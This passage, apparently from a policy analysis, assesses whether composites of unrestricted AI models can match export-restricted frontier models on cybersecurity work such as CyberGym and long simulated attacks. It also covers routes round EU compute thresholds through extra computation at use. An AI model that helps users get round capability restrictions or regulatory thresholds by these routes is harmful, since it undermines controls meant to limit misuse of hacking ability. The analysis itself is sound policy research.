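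One of the three, Opus 4.8, also came from Anthropic. It was the synthesizer for OpenRouter's June panels too, so both advertised substitutes for one Anthropic model relied on another. An order against all of Anthropic's models would have made both much weaker. On SWE-Bench Pro, for example, Fugu's best other worker scores more than ten points below Opus.

Sakana AI could have retrained Fugu without Opus, but that takes time. The company says on its product page, *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model*, that it expects to spend about two weeks training and evaluating new versions when a frontier model comes out. If replacing a lost worker takes as long, customers would have waited through most of the nineteen days. The promise to route around a missing provider implies a faster fix, but Sakana AI doesn't appear to have published a score for Fugu-Ultra with a worker missing.

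The evidence on capability is even weaker. Judging by the steps Anthropic agreed to, the government was mainly worried about hacking, which neither company measured in its June results. OpenRouter tested research reports, while Sakana AI tested programming, science, charts and long documents. A customer who wanted a market analysis could reasonably accept the label "Fable-level", but the label doesn't show whether a foreign user could still get the abilities the government wanted to control.

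For most customers, the easiest substitute was another single model, since Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout and didn't have the delay of a panel. The Decoder collected the first outside tests of Fugu, which had mixed results. AI researcher Ethan Mollick found Fugu-Ultra "incredibly slow", at 30 minutes for his usual coding tests, with results that were fine but not as good as Fable's. Another user used up the whole five-hour allowance of a $20 plan on one prompt and got a worse program than GPT-5.5 had written. A third made a simple game with Fugu for $7.32 in 22 minutes, compared with $37.85 and 79 minutes for Opus 4.8, but liked Fugu's version less. These are single attempts by people posting on social media, so they are only a rough guide.

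There is little evidence that many customers switched. Sakana AI had nearly 500 testers before the launch, but neither Sakana nor OpenRouter appears to have published usage figures for the period.

Sakana AI doesn't offer Fugu in the EU or the wider European Economic Area because it is still working to comply with data-protection law and other EU regulations. These rules apply to the service regardless of which models it uses.

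### Composites on CyberGym

Composite systems are unusually well suited to computer security because a program can often check their results. For example, if a system produces an input meant to crash a piece of software, a program can run the software on that input and check whether it crashes.

The most widely quoted test is CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks from 188 open-source projects. The system gets the source code and a description of a known flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. In May, Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reported a score of 88.45 percent for MDASH, a composite of more than 100 specialised agents. The next entry on the leaderboard scored 83.1 percent.

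MDASH uses strong models for difficult reasoning and cheaper ones to generate arguments in bulk for and against each suspected flaw. A second strong model provides an independent assessment. If the debate doesn't refute a suspected flaw, the system gives the suspicion more weight and then, where possible, confirms the flaw by running the code. Microsoft says it used only generally available models for the CyberGym test, so the system didn't need access to Mythos Preview, the earlier model that Anthropic had limited to selected organisations.

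In August, *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (Suleyman and Gallot, 2026) described a cheaper version, in which a compact security model handles up to 90 percent of the tasks and GPT-5.4, which was behind the frontier by then, handles the rest. Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu-Cyber* reports that a security version of the company's orchestrator scored 86.9 percent on CyberGym, which Sakana AI calls comparable to GPT-5.5-Cyber and Mythos Preview.

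| System | Models in the pool | CyberGym score |
|---|---|---|
| MDASH, May | Generally available frontier and smaller models | 88.45% |
| Fugu-Cyber | Not disclosed | 86.9% |
| MDASH, August | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and GPT-5.4 | 96%, 90.4% or 86.3%, depending on the scoring rule |
| Best rival in Microsoft's August chart | – | 85.6% |

Microsoft's three scores for August differ in what counts as a success. The system scores 96 percent if any crash counts, even one from a flaw that the task wasn't about. It scores 90.4 percent if at least one of its attempts must trigger a known flaw from the benchmark, and 86.3 percent if it must choose a single attempt to submit.

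The headline figure of 96 percent is the least impressive of the three. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that frontier models cause a crash more than 95 percent of the time when any crash counts. Microsoft's chart still compares its 96 percent with rival scores of 83.2 to 85.6 percent. If those rivals followed the strictest rule, the fair comparison is with Microsoft's 86.3 percent, which is close to the best rival's 85.6.

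A tie would still be a good result for such a cheap pool. The drop from 90.4 to 86.3 percent is also encouraging. It is roughly how often the pool produces a right answer but fails to choose it, and this gap is often several times larger when small models vote on mathematics problems.

The advertised 50 percent saving is relative to the best previous version of MDASH, which used three OpenAI models, rather than to Mythos or any other single model.

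None of these results separates the effect of combining models from the effect of good tools. Microsoft concludes that "the harness does the work, and the model is one input", but it doesn't appear to have published a score for its best model working alone with the same tools. Many of the panel studies lack the same control. Fugu-Cyber's result is even harder to interpret because Sakana AI doesn't name the models behind it, so outsiders can't tell whether the result comes mostly from a cyber-specialised frontier model.

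Outside the benchmark, Microsoft's engineers used MDASH to find 16 new vulnerabilities in Windows, four of them critical. It also found all 21 flaws that engineers had planted in an unpublished driver, with no false alarms. In one Windows component, it rediscovered 96 percent of 28 known flaws, partly with the help of an add-on that Microsoft's experts had written for that component. This is strong evidence that unrestricted models can do valuable security work. But an outsider trying to get round a restriction would not have Microsoft's private code, records of past flaws or specialists, so the results overstate what an outsider could do with the same models.

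### How far ahead Mythos was

CyberGym can no longer show whether a composite matches the models that the government restricted. Epoch AI considers it essentially saturated, meaning scores are about as high as flaws in the test allow. About 5 percent of the task descriptions are too vague to identify the right vulnerability. Leading systems can therefore differ a lot in ability and still score within a few points of each other.

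Epoch AI published its review on 11 June, the day before the export order. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 about three. The 90 percent intervals are wide, at 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5. Sceptics who had called the two models equal were often looking at an early version of Mythos Preview or at nearly saturated tests.

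Most of the lead was in exploiting known flaws, and the evidence for a lead in finding new ones was less clear. Among 21 large organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities in May were 262 percent above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and a similar effort with older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

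The gap was widest on long attacks that need many steps. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a significant improvement on these attacks and a more ordinary one on shorter challenges. On one simulated network, according to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed it. Coverage among the other models was therefore zero, so neither a router nor a vote between their complete attempts could have succeeded. An orchestrator might have done better by dividing the work, but composites' general record on long tasks gives little reason to assume so.

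Mythos 5, one of the two models in the June order, was modestly stronger than Mythos Preview. It scored 36.7 percent on a benchmark of complete security operations, compared with 29.2 for Mythos Preview and 16.6 for Opus 4.8, the Anthropic model inside both Fusion and Fugu. A composite would have had to more than double Opus 4.8's score to match Mythos 5. No gain from combining models on ordinary benchmarks comes close to that, except where the composite could check its answers against the benchmark's own tests.

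### Small models and the bugs that Mythos found

AISLE's case for small models rests mainly on an experiment from April. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code and showed it to a group of mostly small or open models. All eight recognised the flaw that Anthropic had featured most prominently, which was in the FreeBSD operating system. The smallest model had 3.6 billion active parameters and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

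The models' results differed much more on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related system. GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, explained the flaw fully. Qwen3 32B, which had done well on the FreeBSD flaw, classed the OpenBSD code as secure. The rankings changed from task to task, and some small open models beat larger commercial ones on a simple test of recognising harmless code. These results are a reasonable argument for using a mixed pool of models, although each task is a single example.

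Recognising a flaw means less if the model also reports flaws in sound code. After a reader raised this problem, Fort showed six models the repaired FreeBSD function three times each. They wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. A majority vote of the six would have been wrong in two of the three rounds and tied in the other.

At that error rate, a scan of 1,000 sound functions would raise about 670 false alarms. The rate in a real scan would probably be lower, because a repaired function looks very much like the faulty one and the test prompt encouraged the models to find something. Fort sees the false alarms as proof that the surrounding system matters, since it has to filter them out.

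Isolating the code also made the task much easier for the small models. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the models received detailed context and hints about what to look for. Semgrep, another security company, gave models the whole file instead in *Needles and haystacks*. Five models, three of them frontier models of the time, had eight attempts each at the OpenBSD flaw, and none gave a completely correct answer. The open model Qwen 3.6-plus came closest, pointing to the right function in all eight attempts but only once as its main finding.

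So the hard part, for large and small models alike, was mostly knowing where to look. Fort proposes running cheap models over everything, which is affordable if the results are then filtered well. AISLE says its system has found more than 180 confirmed vulnerabilities in over 30 projects. The system used a range of models, including Anthropic's, so this record is evidence of what a mixed pool can do with expert support, not what small models can do alone. Fort doesn't claim that the small models could have found and exploited the FreeBSD flaw unaided, and none of them reproduced the most inventive part of Mythos's attack.

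### Waiting for open models

A composite is most likely to survive a ban if its components are open models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can keep copies and run them privately, and no later order can recall those copies. A pool of open models therefore meets the first condition almost permanently, as long as someone had the chance to download them.

Whether such a pool is good enough depends partly on how far open models trail the frontier. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in cybersecurity at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

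One long run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the price of one Opus run would buy about 71 DeepSeek runs. But DeepSeek fell behind even Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than Opus, and the extra runs would gain nothing if they all stalled at the same step. AISI doesn't report what a combination of open models could do.

If open models stay 4 to 7 months behind, restricting the best closed model gives defenders about that much extra time, whether or not anybody builds a composite. AISI warns that open models could take longer to match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, ran an early test of this. It found that Kimi K3, another open model, scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, one of the newer and harder benchmarks, and outperformed GLM-5.2.

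Combining models helps people get round a restriction only if the combination is available before a single open model can do the same job. In June, users who waited regained access to Fable 5 in less than three weeks.

### Biology

Much less is known about biology, the other field in which governments worry most about misuse. No public study appears to test whether a composite of weaker models can match a restricted model on dangerous biological work. Composites do well on GPQA, which includes graduate-level biology questions, but exam answers are a poor measure of what someone could do in a laboratory. The cybersecurity results are also a poor guide, and AISI says that they support no conclusions about other capabilities. A composite would have more trouble telling its good answers from its bad ones in biology, because checking a biological claim may take a slow and expensive experiment,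 while software can check an attempted crash in seconds.

### Training thresholds and extra computation at use

Thresholds impose duties on developers rather than limiting access, so they raise a different problem from the June order. If every model in a pool is above the EU's threshold, each developer has to evaluate its own model, but that doesn't require anyone to evaluate the combination. If every model is below the threshold, the duties don't apply. For example, three models trained with 5 × 10^24 operations each would together exceed the threshold of 10^25, but the Act counts each model's training separately.

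Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine four ways to get more capability without crossing a threshold. A developer can fine-tune an existing model heavily, train a model on another model's outputs, enlarge a trained model instead of starting again, or use more computation each time someone uses the model. Voting, panels and repeated sampling are all examples of the last method, although Pistillo and Villalobos mention such combinations only briefly, as a subject for further research.

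They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation on each use can replace about a 100-fold increase in training computation. For most abilities the benefit then levels off, though it continues further in mathematics and programming. Smaller systems gain less. In one mathematics test they cite, drawing ten times as many samples helped about as much as five times the training computation. At that rate, drawing ten samples per question could bring a model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations up to the level of one at the EU's line. The system would need a good way to pick the best sample, and mathematics is one of the subjects where this method works best.

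Pistillo and Villalobos doubt that many companies would choose this route, because it makes every answer more expensive. Their figures allow a rough estimate of when it stops paying. A model trained with 10^24 operations needs about 10^11 operations per token. Multiplying that by 1,000 gives 10^14, compared with about 10^12 for a model with 100 times the training. The extra cost of use would cancel the training saved, about 10^26 operations, after roughly

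10^26 / 10^14 = 10^12 tokens

or a billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. A popular assistant would reach that quickly, so its developer would do better to train the larger model and comply with the law. A small group that needed only a few thousand answers would never reach it. The loophole is therefore least attractive to the large developers that the thresholds mainly target.

There appears to be no documented case of a developer splitting a system into smaller models to stay below a threshold. Such a case would also be hard to recognise, because a company that trains a smaller model and samples from it repeatedly could be avoiding the law, saving money or both. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* points out that companies already want to use less computing power because it costs money, and that a threshold only gives them another reason.

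Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting the computation from unusually heavy use towards a model's training total. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would then cross the EU's threshold if its developer ran it with enough extra computation to match a model trained with more than 10^25. They admit that enforcement would be difficult, because hundreds of models are large enough that they might qualify. Composites would make enforcement even harder, because the developer of an open model can't know whether a stranger will sample from it once or a thousand times, or combine it with five others.

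SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, came closer to covering combinations of models. It would have extended some duties to a copy of a covered model "that has been combined with other software". Those duties could have applied to a panel that included a covered model, but not to a pool of only smaller models.

### How much composites weaken these rules

Some evidence supports Trask's view that composites have already made model bans pointless. Within a day of losing access to Fable 5, customers could buy research reports of similar measured quality. MDASH found serious flaws in Windows using generally available models while Anthropic was still limiting access to Mythos Preview. A rule that treats one model as the only source of a capability will often be wrong, and composites make this more likely.

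But the customers in June were replacing a product they had lost, and the government had not forbidden the replacement. Nobody has shown that a composite of unrestricted models had the hacking abilities that worried the government. People who did want to get round a restriction would usually have found it simpler to use another single model or wait a short time than to build a composite.

How much a composite weakens a rule depends on how far ahead the restricted model is. If a rival single model is almost as good, the rule achieves little even without composites. If the lead is large, as it was on long simulated attacks, combining weaker models has not been shown to close it. Composites matter most when the lead is in between, and a panel can match the restricted model but no other single model can. Fable 5's lead on research reports was in this range. Its lead in cybersecurity may have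 been outside it, but the published tests don't settle this.

Before restricting a model, a government could run the best available combination of unrestricted models on harder tests such as ExploitBench and on long simulated attacks, and compare the results with those of the model it wants to restrict. No such comparison appears to be public. Researchers have also warned that people can misuse models in combination even when each one is safe on its own, which is another reason to test combinations.

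Governments can also regulate access to a service, whatever models it uses. Sakana AI already restricts access to Fugu-Cyber voluntarily. Customers have to describe their intended use and provide verified contact details, and the company reviews each application by hand. A law requiring such checks could cover a commercial service that combines models as easily as one that uses a single model, but it would not apply to someone who runs open models on private machines.
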